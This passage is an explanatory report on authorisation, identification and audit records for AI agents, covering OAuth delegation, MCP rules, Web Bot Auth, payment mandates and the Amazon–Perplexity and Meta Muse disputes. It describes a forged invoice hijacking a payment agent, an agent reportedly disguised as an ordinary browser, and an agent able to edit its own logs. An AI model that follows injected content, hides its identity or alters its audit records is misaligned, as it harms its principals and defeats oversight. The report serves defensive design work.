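The bank also has to trust the authorisation server to have kept the chain complete. That may be good enough when the company runs one server, but when several organisations exchange the token in turn, the last service has to trust every one of them to have kept the earlier names. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that no interoperable rules exist for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating such a chain. The paper, by staff at Oracle, JPMorgan Chase, Telefónica and Aryaka, proposes six ways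 to do it, which vary in how much of the chain they disclose and whether anyone can verify it.

*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) finds that existing specifications lack something more basic, a common way to represent a delegated actor across different kinds of token or to classify what sort of actor it is. The bank may be unable to tell whether "payment-agent" in a token refers to a language model or an ordinary script.

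### A token for one payment

The payments.create scope permits any number of payments until the token expires. Inside the company, one order may pass through several small programs, such as one that checks the budget and another that writes to the ledger. If each program forwards the same access token, the token may end up in a log file or a crash report. Kasselman and colleagues describe a thief who finds it there and uses it to start a new transaction for a larger amount.

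Transaction tokens are meant to prevent this. When an order enters the company's systems, the first program to receive it exchanges the access token for one that covers only that transaction. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) gives the example of an order to buy 100 Microsoft shares. The token contains the action, the ticker symbol, the quantity and a unique transaction number, and it expires after six minutes. The issuer signs it, so any later program can detect a change to the quantity.

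For Alice's payment, the token would contain the supplier, the account number and the amount. But these details may come from the program that requests the token. If a fraudster's invoice has already led the agent to enter the fraudster's account number, the token will contain that number, and every later program that checks the signature will find it valid.

A transaction token also works only within one trust domain, so the bank would not accept it. The company's systems could exchange it for a new access token before they contact the bank. Services need extra fields in the token to treat agents differently from other programs. *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, an April 2026 IETF proposal, would add one field for the agent that performs the action and another for the person or system that started it.

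### Services that belong to other companies

If the accounting system is a cloud service from another firm, with its own authorisation server, that server would not normally accept a token from Alice's company. The IETF's *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (2026) sets out a general solution. The agent gets a signed grant from the authorisation server at Alice's company and exchanges it for an access token at the other firm's server.

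*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) adapts this to the common case where the accounting firm already lets Alice log in through her company's identity provider. The provider signs an assertion about Alice when she logs in. The agent's software passes the assertion to the accounting firm's server, which already trusts the provider and issues a token. Okta markets this protocol as Cross App Access and urges software makers to adopt it.

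The Model Context Protocol offers the same mechanism through an extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization. An administrator approves a tool once, and every employee in the right group is connected to it at their next login, without a consent screen. mcp.directory's *MCP Enterprise-Managed Authorization, Explained (2026)* (2026) dates the stable version to 18 June. According to the Model Context Protocol project, Anthropic has implemented the extension for Claude, and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code and services such as Asana, Canva and Figma support it. Okta was the only identity provider at launch. The project also lists Atlassian, but Atlassian describes its own version as a private beta, so support is less mature than it appears from the list.

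The extension should reduce the consent fatigue that NIST described. The OpenID Foundation's white paper predicts that people will face thousands of permission requests as agents multiply. But the administrator decides access based on Alice's groups and roles. If her role lets her edit supplier records, an agent connected this way may be able to edit them too, even though paying this week's invoices doesn't require it. The accounting firm can still narrow the access, because it issues its own token and chooses the scopes.

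None of this helps if the bank has no sign-on arrangement with Alice's company, or if the agent is dealing with a website that has no existing relationship with Alice or her company.

### The rules of the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol's early design had no authentication. Its current rules, dated 28 July 2026 and set out in *Authorization* (2026), still make authorisation optional, so a tool can follow the protocol and accept requests from anyone. The rules cover only tools that an agent reaches over the web. A tool that runs on Alice's own machine should instead take its credentials from the machine's environment, and these may well be static keys.

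If a web-based tool uses authorisation, the agent's software first sends a request without a token. The tool rejects it and replies with where to find the authorisation server and which scopes to request. The software identifies itself to that server, Alice approves the request in her browser, and the agent gets a token for this tool only.

The OpenID Foundation criticised how agents' software identified itself in a 2025 white paper. Any program could register with an authorisation server and receive credentials, which created large numbers of anonymous clients. The July rules deprecate that method in favour of identifying software by a web address where its maker publishes details about it. This alone doesn't prevent impersonation of software that runs on a user's own machine.

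The strictest rules concern tokens meant for another tool. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a tool to reject any token that the server did not issue for it, and forbids it from forwarding the one it received. If the accounting tool needs to contact the bank, it must get a separate token. A malicious tool therefore can't use the agent's token at another tool that applies the check. But the tokens are still bearer tokens, so a thief who copies one can use it at the tool it was issued for.

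The rules on extra permissions are looser. Suppose the agent has been reading supplier records and now tries to correct an address. The accounting tool rejects the change and lists the scope required. The agent's software should then request a new token with that scope and all the scopes it requested before, so that it keeps the access it needs for other steps. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, explains that agents' tasks can last a long time and require more privileges as new information comes in. This approach is practical, but the agent's permissions grow as the task goes on, so a fraudulent invoice that arrives late in the task may reach an agent that can do far more than it could at the start.

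### Finished standards and drafts

Companies already sell products based on several of these mechanisms, but most of the specifications are unfinished. Even the Model Context Protocol's July rules build on OAuth 2.1, which is an IETF draft.

| Mechanism | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Token exchange (RFC 8693) | Published on the IETF's standards track in January 2020 |
| Transaction tokens | Working-group draft 11, July 2026; expires 31 January 2027 |
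| Identity chaining across domains | Working-group draft 14, 2 June 2026 |
| Identity Assertion grant (Cross App Access) | Working-group draft 04, 21 May 2026, with an expiry date of 22 November |
| Model Context Protocol authorisation | Revision of 28 July 2026; optional |
| Enterprise-Managed Authorization | Stable extension since June 2026; off by default |
| Verifiable actor chains | Draft by individual contributors, 15 June 2026; expires 17 December |

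IETF drafts expire after six months unless someone renews them, so expiry alone doesn't mean work has stopped. The Identity Assertion grant seems to be the draft with the most commercial use. Parecki (2026) told the working group in May that the latest version took account of comments from several firms implementing it.

### Scopes that don't fit the task

Alice told the agent to pay the invoices that had arrived from suppliers already on the company's books. The closest scope in the example is payments.create, which does not specify the suppliers, the amounts or that each invoice should be paid only once. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, describes the scopes in the Model Context Protocol and Google's A2A protocol as coarse-grained.

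A single token for several services can also give an agent more access than it needs, because RFC 8693 treats the request as asking for every listed scope at every listed service. Suppose an agent needs to read mail, read supplier records in the accounting system and create payments at the bank. If it requests one token with "read" and "create" scopes for all three services, it also requests permission to send mail, add suppliers and read the company's bank statements. A fraudster could exploit this access to add a supplier and then pay it. Using a separate token for each service avoids the extra permissions but takes more requests.

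More detailed scopes would help, but someone has to choose them before the agent starts work. Zhou and Zhang explain that this is hard because the agent may learn which records it needs only after reading the first invoice, and because two ways of doing the same job may need different permissions. Kasselman and colleagues expect a planning step to turn the task into a list of permissions, but they do not specify how in their draft.

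An agent may also make the same payment twice. If the bank's reply gets lost, the agent may be unable to confirm whether the payment went through and may send it again, which its token permits.

### Valid tokens and a wrong payment

Delegation does not stop the forged-invoice attack described earlier. The invoice agent reads the invoice and passes a payment order, with the fraudster's account number, to the payment sub-agent. Alice's token is valid, and the sub-agent is genuine and allowed by the company to make payments, so the authorisation server issues the delegated token. That token lists Alice as the subject, payment-agent as the actor and payments.create as the scope. The bank therefore has no reason to refuse, and it pays the fraudster.

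This is the confused deputy problem from the first section. Better delegation has made the records clearer but hasn't stopped the payment. The Model Context Protocol's security rules use the same term for a narrower flaw, in which an attacker uses a tool that sits between an agent and another service to get a token without the user's consent. The rules require such a tool to get consent for each new client, which wouldn't help here because Alice consented to the agent and its scope.

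Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that influences a decision from information that grants authority. An invoice has to influence the payment, since the agent gets the amount from it, but it shouldn't be able to authorise a new account number. A token the server issued before the invoice arrived can't enforce that distinction unless its scope already excludes new accounts.

The World Bank reached a similar conclusion about government services. At a webinar on 11 November 2026, part of a joint effort with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, its digital specialist Marie Eichholtzer assessed how well existing systems answer four questions about an agent. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports her ratings:

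- Who is the person approving the action? Strong, where a national ID system exists.
- On whose behalf is the agent acting? Partial.
- May this person represent this company? Weak, and often dependent on administrative records alone.
- Does this specific action fall within the agent's authority? Still "to be built".

These are one specialist's judgements, not test results, but they fit the invoice example closely. OAuth can handle the first two questions reasonably well within one company. It assumes the answer to the third, that Alice may spend the company's money. The bank can't answer the fourth question about the forged invoice.

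Eichholtzer also listed what every grant of authority should record, including the person represented, who made the grant, the permitted acts and their limits, whether people must act jointly, and whether the agent may delegate further. The fields in RFC 8693 cover only part of this. A company that requires two signatures on large payments, for example, would have to record that requirement elsewhere.

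The ITU has set up a focus group to work on the gap, with its first in-person meeting in Paris on 30 November and 1 December. The group prepares material for standards bodies but can't issue binding standards itself.

A draft IETF extension to OAuth goes further towards checking a single act. When an order arrives, the bank could reply with a challenge that describes that operation. The agent would take the challenge to the authorisation server, which would obtain any approval needed and issue a transaction token as evidence. If Alice has to approve, the protection depends on her noticing the wrong account number. Some shopping protocols use signed payment mandates, which are meant to do something similar for purchases.

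### Whether to extend OAuth or replace it

Kasselman and colleagues argue for extending existing mechanisms. They think many agent projects have unknowingly reinvented them, which risks incompatible systems and duplicated work. In its white paper, the OpenID Foundation raises a related concern that vendors will each build their own agent identity system, leaving developers with many separate integrations, each with different weaknesses. The Identity Assertion grant supports the case for extending existing mechanisms, since its designers combined two existing OAuth specifications and several large companies adopted the result while it was still a draft.

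Some researchers argue for a new approach. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) of Huawei object that a token's contents are fixed once the server issues it, while agents come up with actions that nobody listed beforehand and pass work on to other agents. They would treat each delegation as a contract with conditions, such as "expires in 10 seconds" or "valid only on secure hardware". The system stores these contracts in a graph that connects people, agents and resources. Each time the payment sub-agent requests an action, the system checks whether the graph still contains a valid path from Alice, through the invoice agent, to that action. If Alice withdraws her permission, the next check fails.

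The complaint that a token's contents are fixed is weaker than it sounds. Tokens can be very short-lived, and Jones gives an example that lasts one minute. A service can also check a token with the authorisation server each time it is used, or apply its own rules. The complaint about agents that delegate to other agents is stronger, because a receiving service has to ignore the earlier actors in a token.

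Ibrahim and Li's proposal also departs less from existing practice than their criticism suggests. It adds conditions to a company's access rules without rewriting them, and runs on OpenFGA, an open-source authorisation system. Their formal proofs and speed measurements on synthetic data show that the design is consistent and practical to run, but not how it would fare against an attacker. It would probably work best inside one company. The bank can't search the company's graph, so the company would have to send the bank a signed statement of what the graph permits, which would look very much like a token.

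Either approach could stop the forged invoice by recording that the payment sub-agent may pay only the accounts on file. Someone still has to turn Alice's one-sentence instruction into that rule. Zhou and Zhang describe research systems that try to do this automatically, including one that chooses a token's scopes by how closely their meaning matches the task. If the matching goes wrong, the agent gets a valid token with the wrong permissions.

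## Identifying agents to outside websites and shops

OAuth tokens work between organisations that have already arranged to trust one another's servers. Suppose Alice asks the invoice agent to buy an office printer for no more than £300, and the agent finds one at an online shop that has never dealt with her company. The shop has no access to the company's login system or its register of agents. It receives web requests and has to decide whether they come from a person, a useful program or a harmful one.

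### Names, addresses and shared secrets

Websites have mostly relied on the User-Agent and IP address to identify agents. The User-Agent is a line of text that browsers and bots normally send to name their software. The IP address a request comes from can identify an agent's operator, because some operators publish the ranges their agents use. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), an IETF draft by staff at Cloudflare and Google, explains why neither is good enough.

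Anyone can put any name in the User-Agent line. Even an honest agent may send an uninformative name. If it works through Chromium, the open-source browser that Chrome is based on, it may need to identify itself as Chromium so that pages display properly.

IP addresses are harder to fake but difficult to interpret. When an agent runs on a rented cloud machine, the cloud provider owns the address and lists it among its own ranges. The agent's operator then lists the same address, and little connects it to the company renting the machine. An operator could buy a dedicated block of addresses, but this is expensive and takes specialist knowledge, and the block may have a bad reputation from earlier use. If the agent runs in Alice's own browser, its requests come from the same office address as everything else she does online.

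An operator could instead share a secret with every site. This works for a few partners, but the invoice agent might visit any shop on the internet, and the secret becomes harder to replace as more sites hold it.

### A signed request, step by step

The IETF's Web Bot Auth working group is developing a method that needs no earlier relationship between the agent and the site. It relies on proof of possession. For the printer, it would work like this:

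1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one at a standard location on its website. The web address of this key list becomes the agent's identifier.
2. Before the agent requests a page, its software signs parts of the request with the private key. The signature must cover the shop's hostname or the page's full address, and a pointer to the key list. It also covers the time of signing, an expiry time, a fingerprint of the key and a label that marks this as a Web Bot Auth signature.
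3. The agent sends the request with three extra headers, which contain the signature, a description of what it covers, and the pointer.
4. The shop fetches the key list over an encrypted connection, unless it already has a recent copy, and finds the key with the matching fingerprint. A proxy in front of the shop can do this on its behalf.
5. The shop checks the signature and the expiry time. If both are good, it knows that someone who holds a key from that list signed those parts of the request.
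6. The shop applies its own policy. It might let the agent browse but not buy, limit how many pages it may request in a minute, or block it.

The operator can replace its keys without losing its identifier, because the address of its key list stays the same. The shop must store each key with the address it came from. Otherwise the shop could attribute one operator's requests to another, and the operator whose name was misused would have no way to find out.

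The minimum signature may cover only the shop's hostname. Anyone who obtains one such signed request can reuse the signature for any other page at the same shop, with different contents, until it expires, much like a bearer token. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, and suggest that agents also sign the type of request and the page's path.

They don't require agents to sign a request's contents. Most automated traffic only fetches pages, and computing a digest of the contents would force every agent to hold a whole request in memory before sending it. Leaving the contents unsigned makes sense for a search engine's crawler, but the invoice agent's order would probably include the printer model, the quantity and the delivery address there. A careful shop could refuse the order and ask for a new signature that covers a digest of the contents, along with a one-time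 number to prevent reuse.

### What the shop can conclude

A valid signature doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether it is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. A fraudster can register a domain, publish a key and sign every request correctly. The draft is mainly meant to let a site tell when it is dealing with the same party as before.

Recognizing a returning agent is still useful. A shop can give faster service to an agent that has placed honest orders for six months, and block its address if it starts using stolen cards. The operator can then switch to a new address, which the protocol isn't designed to prevent. But the new address has no history, so a sensible shop would trust it no more than any other unfamiliar one.

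A companion draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let an operator publish its agent's identity, purpose and expected rate of requests. Like the Agent Cards in Google's A2A protocol, these are the operator's own claims.

A signature identifies only the agents that choose to sign, which is its central limitation. An evasive agent can omit it and present itself as an ordinary browser. The shop can't treat a missing signature as a warning, because most web requests have none. Meunier and Major accept this and write that their protocol is for honest clients that want sites to recognise them. Against an adaptive attacker, the protocol mainly helps by protecting honest operators from impersonation and letting sites separate out recognised agents and focus other checks on the remaining traffic.

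Nor does a signature reveal a hijacked agent, whose software would sign an unwanted order like any other.

### Who signs and who checks

According to *web-bot-auth*, an explainer on a personal blog, OpenAI signs its agent's requests and Google has been experimenting with signatures. The explainer lists Cloudflare, Amazon's web firewall and the hosting company Vercel among the services that check these signatures. Because each service handles traffic for many websites, a few services can check signatures for many sites without the owners writing any code. Amazon's cloud business can verify agents that Amazon bars from its own shop.

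Cloudflare proposed the method in May 2025, along with an alternative based on certificates that attracted less interest. The working group planned to send the main specifications to the IETF's steering group by 30 April 2026, but in July it was still discussing an individual draft. The version it adopted dates from September and expires on 5 March 2027. Companies have therefore deployed a method that may change. The draft already allows sites to accept an older form of one header because some agents still send it.

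A separate IETF group, AI Preferences, is working on a way for publishers to state how AI systems may use their content. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, points out that the group's work doesn't authenticate crawlers or enforce the preferences. A site that wants to hold a particular agent to its stated preferences would also need a way to recognise that agent.

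### What payment schemes add

A shop selling to an AI agent cares more about getting paid and avoiding a disputed charge than about the agent's name. Two schemes from 2025 address these concerns.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses the same underlying standard for signed web requests. Visa approves agents, and merchants check the agents' signatures against keys they can look up. Each signed message is specific to the merchant and indicates whether the agent is browsing or paying. It can also include payment details and information that helps the shop recognise a returning customer. Unlike Web Bot Auth alone, the protocol gives the shop a third party, Visa, that has vetted the agent.

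Google's Agent Payments Protocol focuses on the customer's consent. It is built around mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what the customer has authorised. In the version Google announced in September 2025, a cart mandate covers specific goods at a set price, and the customer signs it after seeing them. An intent mandate covers purchases the agent will make later, when the customer is absent, within limits such as a maximum price. A third mandate, sent to the payment network, shows that an agent took part.

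For the printer, each kind of evidence would prove something different:

| What the shop or its payment provider checks | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| User-Agent name | Nothing reliable | Who or what sent the request |
| IP address | Which network the request came from | Who was using that network |
| Web Bot Auth signature | The holder of a key published at a known address signed parts of the request | Whether the agent acts for Alice |
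| Trusted Agent Protocol | An agent that Visa has approved is browsing or paying at this shop | Whether Alice wanted this printer |
| Intent mandate | Alice authorised a purchase within stated limits | Whether she would have chosen this printer |
| Cart mandate | Alice approved this printer at this price | Whether she read the details, and whether she may spend the company's money |

Only the intent mandate suits an agent working alone, but it is weaker than the cart mandate. If Alice's intent mandate permits any printer under £300, a dishonest seller who manipulates the agent can still sell her a bad printer for £299. The cart mandate would prevent this only if she checked the screen carefully before signing.

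Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provable Authority* that an agent can still produce a valid signature after its principal has lost the authority to spend, or for a transaction that differs from the one a person approved. Their company, ChainIT, which sells identity products, proposes a credential for one exact payment. As with a transaction token, any change to the payee or amount would be detectable, but this credential works only once. The agent could pay alone within set limits, but a new payee or changed destination would require a person's biometric approval.

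The design also sets money aside before it issues the credential. Otherwise, two simultaneous requests might each be checked against the same remaining budget and together overspend it. These precautions are sensible, but they work only if the bank or payment service enforces the credential. A shop or bank outside the scheme would see an ordinary payment.

### Amazon and Perplexity

All these methods assume that an agent wants the site to recognise it. Amazon's disputes with two agent makers show why it might not.

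Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an agent that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025), Amazon mainly accuses Perplexity of committing computer fraud by failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person. Amazon also alleges that Perplexity agreed to pause agent shopping in 2024 and later resumed it with the agent disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*.

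In March 2026, Maxine Chesney, a federal judge in California, barred Comet from Amazon's site while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, suspended the ban about a week later.

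On 4 August the appeals court overturned it. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judges considered Amazon unlikely to win under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, or a similar California law. They reasoned that the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. Another law firm, Ballard Spahr (2026), quotes the court as calling the agent "a tool, not a person". It adds that the decision depended partly on how Comet works, because information from the screen passed through the customer's own device.

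The court limited that ruling to the facts then before it and returned the case to the lower court, Retail Insight Network reports. The ruling therefore gives no general right to send agents anywhere. Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider, but the request failed in September. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon then filed an amended complaint, which relies on contract law instead and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with data from its own servers.

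Eslinger (2026) reports in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* that on 1 December a federal judge dismissed parts of the amended suit but allowed Amazon's claims about Comet on iPhones and iPads to proceed. The appeals court gave weight to the path that information took, so the outcome might differ between two versions of the same agent that look identical to the customer.

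### Amazon and Muse

Meta launched a personal agent called Muse on 8 September 2026, and within about a week it was the most popular free app in Apple's US store. On 20 September Amazon began blocking it. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a message that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating the conditions of use they had accepted. Meta had already declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse.

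According to Constantin, Amazon complains that Meta never told it Muse would visit, that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, and that Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details. Amazon also accuses Muse of scraping account data and bypassing the personalised parts of its shopping pages.

Meta had addressed the point about login details when it launched Muse, saying that passwords go into secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them. This applies the token-vault idea to a consumer's password. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* adds that Muse asks for confirmation before sensitive actions and that a second agent, Sentinel, has to approve anything Muse sends online. Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site* notes that Muse can pay with a single-use card number. These measures protect the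 customer, but they don't identify the agent to Amazon. If Muse logs in with the customer's password, Amazon also faces the shared-password problem from the first section.

Both sides have a commercial interest in the outcome. Amazon sells advertising on its pages and develops its own shopping agents. Perplexity benefits if its agent can visit any site, and it called the lawsuit a "bald attempt" to keep out agents that don't see adverts, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. TechCentral.ie's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent* reports that Amazon lets no outside agents into its shop, so better security from Meta might not have prevented the block.

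Amazon's spokesperson compared agents to food-delivery apps, which she said should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon says its own agent for buying from other shops identifies itself and lets brands opt out. Amazon asked Meta for the same option but didn't get it.

The comparison with a delivery app depends on whether the agent is a separate business or the customer's tool. A delivery app is a business that operates between the restaurant and the diner, and a restaurant can reasonably choose its business partners. The appeals court treated Comet as the customer's tool, which makes it more like a browser, and shops rarely get to choose which browsers their customers use.

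Proof, a company that sells identity checks for agents, drew a different lesson from the Muse block. In Biometric Update's *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity* (2026), it describes an "Agent Evidentiary Gap" between what an agent can do and what it can prove someone authorised it to do. That gap exists, but a signed mandate from every Muse customer would probably not have let Muse in, because customer authorisation was hardly Amazon's concern. Judge Chesney had accepted that Comet's users gave permission, and still ruled for Amazon.

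An agent maker that expects a site to refuse its agent therefore has little reason to sign the agent's requests. A signature would let Amazon, for example, block Muse with a single rule. Amazon evidently recognised Muse without a signature, but a small shop has fewer ways to recognise an agent. Makers are more likely to sign if enough sites treat identified agents better than anonymous traffic, for instance by allowing them more requests or interrupting them less often.

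### The people behind the agents

Identifying an agent may also expose the person who uses it. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, fits a budget, and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Visits to a few airline websites would reveal far less than those instructions. She worries most that services could use agents' identifiers, or other information exchanged to establish trust, to link one person's activities across many sites. Websites can already track people, but an agent's messages might also reveal what its user was trying to achieve.

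Meunier and Major reply that keys should represent a role, a company or a service, never an individual. If a large provider signs for all its customers with the same key, a shop learns only that one of them has visited. But then the shop can't use the signature to distinguish Alice from an abusive customer of the same provider, so it would have to block all the provider's customers or ask the provider for help. Even a company key identifies Alice fairly well if she is the only employee who buys printers.

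The draft *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes another approach, which would let a site separate wanted from unwanted traffic, and limit how much an agent sends, without tying a request to a particular sender. The Web Bot Auth group gave this proposal and the signature draft 40 minutes each at its July meeting. Anonymous admission would suit a site mainly concerned about too many requests. A shop investigating a fraudulent order would presumably still want to identify the sender, but it could ask for identification at checkout and leave browsing anonymous.

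Flanagan makes a similar distinction. A service can establish that an agent has the authority for an action without knowing who granted it. A shop selling a printer to an agent might need to know only that somebody has guaranteed payment of up to £300 and where to send it.

### Who decides which agents get in

Another objection is that identification favours large companies. Site operators are likely to admit agents they have heard of and hesitate over new ones, even when the new ones sign their requests correctly. Staff at Google and Cloudflare wrote the signature draft, and Cloudflare also checks signatures for other people's websites. If a few such intermediaries blocked unknown agents by default, they could control which new agents can use much of the web.

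The draft's design partly addresses this. An operator needs only a website on which to publish a key, which costs much less than a dedicated block of IP addresses, and it doesn't need approval from a central body. A small developer can therefore prove as well as Google can that it is the same operator a site dealt with before. Meunier and Major also write that their document gives sites no grounds to treat unsigned requests differently, although it leaves the decision to each site.

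An easily obtained identifier doesn't give an agent a reputation, however. The protocol gives sites no way to share their assessments of an agent, so a new agent must earn trust slowly, one site at a time, or go through an intermediary that serves many sites, which gives the intermediary more power. Similarly, Visa's approval reassures shops about the agents in its scheme but gives Visa a say over which agents are included.

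The same objection came up in the Amazon case. Civil-liberties organisations supported Perplexity in two filings, ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) and EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, joined the second. According to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026), the appeals court wrote that a ban would "impair consumer choice" and hold back a young technology. That concern is strongest for a shop as large as Amazon, whose refusal can decide whether a shopping agent is worth having. If a small printer shop turns the invoice agent away, Alice can buy from another shop.

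## Recording what agents do

Suppose Alice's company discovers in December that it paid a fraudster in November. An investigator must determine whether a thief used a stolen token, a forged invoice hijacked the agent, or the agent exceeded its authority on its own. Kasselman and colleagues treat the records needed for this as a security control, and their IETF draft requires companies to keep enough of them to reconstruct what an agent did and what authority it had at the time.

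Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that every consequential action should be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. After reviewing 89 sources, they conclude that few documented deployments reliably do all three from end to end.

### One payment, written down

Kasselman and colleagues list seven things that audit events must record. The first seven rows below apply their list to one payment by the invoice agent, and the last four add details an investigator would want.

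| Field | Entry | In the draft's minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | accounts/invoice-agent | Yes |
| Person it acts for | alice | Yes |
| Resource | The bank's payment interface | Yes |
| Action and decision | payments.create, allowed | Yes |
| Time and task number | 12 November 2026, 10:42:07; task 318 | Yes |
| Risk state | Checks on program and host passed at 10:15 | Yes |
| Revocation or other remedy, with its cause | None | Yes |
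| Details of the action | £1,840 to account 20461973, for invoice 4471 | Not explicitly |
| What led to it | The e-mail in record 1 of task 318 | No |
| Credential | A hash of the access token | No, but the draft recommends this over logging the full token |
| Outcome | Accepted, with the bank's reference number | No |

Every record of a job includes the same task number, so an investigator can find them all with one search. The recorded decision matters most when it is a refusal, because if the bank turns down a payment and the agent then tries another route, the refusal shows where the trouble began.

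The first seven entries would be identical for an honest invoice and a forged one. Only the account number and the e-mail differ. Surapani and colleagues describe a tool call more fully than the draft does, including its arguments (here, the amount and the account) and evidence of where the information behind it came from. They trace authority, which passed from Alice to the agent, separately from content, which passed from the invoice to the payment order. The fraud shows up only when the content is traced, and a company that records only the draft's minimum may have no trace of it.

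### What the agent, a gateway and the bank can see

The agent's program and the bank can each log the same payment. Many companies also put a gateway between their agents and outside services. Every request is supposed to pass through this program, so it could log the payment too.

| Who keeps the record | What it sees | What it misses | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's program | Alice's instruction, the text the model read, and every request the model made | Orders that a thief sends from another machine with a copied token | Anyone who controls the program or its host, perhaps including the agent |
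| A gateway | Each request and reply that passes through it | Anything that goes around it, and often the text the model read | The gateway's administrators, or an intruder there |
| The bank | The order as it arrived, the credential and the result | Alice's instruction and the invoice | The bank's staff, or an intruder there |

The agent's own log is the most detailed and the easiest to corrupt, since an agent that can run commands on its host might be able to edit it. The bank's log is much harder for an agent or a fraudster to reach, but it doesn't show why the payment happened. Comparing the two logs can reveal more than either does alone. For example, a payment that appears in the bank's log but not in the agent's suggests a stolen token.

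In the IETF draft *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose that each participant record its own behaviour. A receiving service records the request it observed, regardless of what the agent reported. They treat the agent as untrusted and the store that holds the records as only partly trusted, because the services' records can contradict it. They also want the store to be separate from the agent. A company that runs both can keep logs that are useful to its own engineers, but outsiders have to trust the company that the logs are accurate.

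Their design can't help if a service refuses to record what happened, or if all the operators collude. In their example, a customer asks for a cheap flight and ends up with a business-class ticket that he can't cancel. His agent, the booking agency's agent and the airline's agent all took part. If the airline keeps no record, or a false one, the customer may be unable to show which agent went wrong.

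### Shared formats

An investigator can combine these logs only if they refer to the same events in compatible ways. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose four kinds of record: conversations with people or other agents, actions, delegations, and changes in what the agent is allowed to do. Each record contains an identifier for the whole task and a pointer to the event that led to the recorded one. An investigator can follow the pointers back from the bank payment to the invoice and then to Alice's instruction.

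Records of permission changes are useful for long tasks, during which an agent may gain scopes. If the changes are recorded in order, a reviewer can work out what the agent was allowed to do at any point in the task, which the final list of scopes doesn't show.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common formats that software engineers widely use to follow a request through many programs. Its conventions for generative AI give standard names to details such as the agent, the model, the tool called and the amount of text processed, so a company with agents from several makers can search all their records in the same way. In 2025 the project still marked these conventions as under development. They leave out the text of prompts and replies unless someone chooses to include it.

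Engineers designed tracing tools to find faults and slow programs, and these tools often keep only a sample of the traces to save money. A sampled trace makes a poor audit log because most of an agent's payments could be missing from it. Kühlewind (2026) writes in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* that logs, traces and authorisation systems each capture part of what happened, but there is no common way to connect a person's intent to the resulting actions across organisations. She and Birkholz propose extending existing trace identifiers with the agent's identity, the delegation chain and the permissions in force.

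### What vendors let customers see

Customers who rent an agent depend on what its maker chooses to expose. Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent, describes an option to export events in OpenTelemetry's format. The events include each request to the model and each tool call, with the tool's name, the call's duration and whether it succeeded. By default, they omit the text of the user's prompts. Because the agent itself produces these records on the user's machine, they have the same weaknesses as any other records an agent keeps about itself.

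Microsoft's documentation from the same period describes audit records for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software. Each record lists the user, the time, the application, and the files and other resources that Copilot accessed to produce an answer. It doesn't include the prompt or the answer, though administrators can find them with separate tools. Microsoft writes the records on its own servers, where the customer's employees can't edit them, but the customer also has no easy way to check that they are complete.

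### Chaining the records together

Kasselman and colleagues require audit records to be tamper-evident, meaning an auditor can detect a change even if nobody could prevent it. They don't specify a method, but a common one is a hash chain. It uses a hash function, H, to compute short fingerprints like the digest by which SPIRE recognises an agent's package. For a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint.

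In a chain, each fingerprint depends on the current record and the previous fingerprint:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

The chain begins with a fixed value, h(0). Suppose the log for Alice's task has four records:

1. The agent reads the e-mail with invoice 4471.
2. The agent looks up the supplier.
3. The agent orders a payment of £1,840 to account 20461973.
4. The bank accepts the order.

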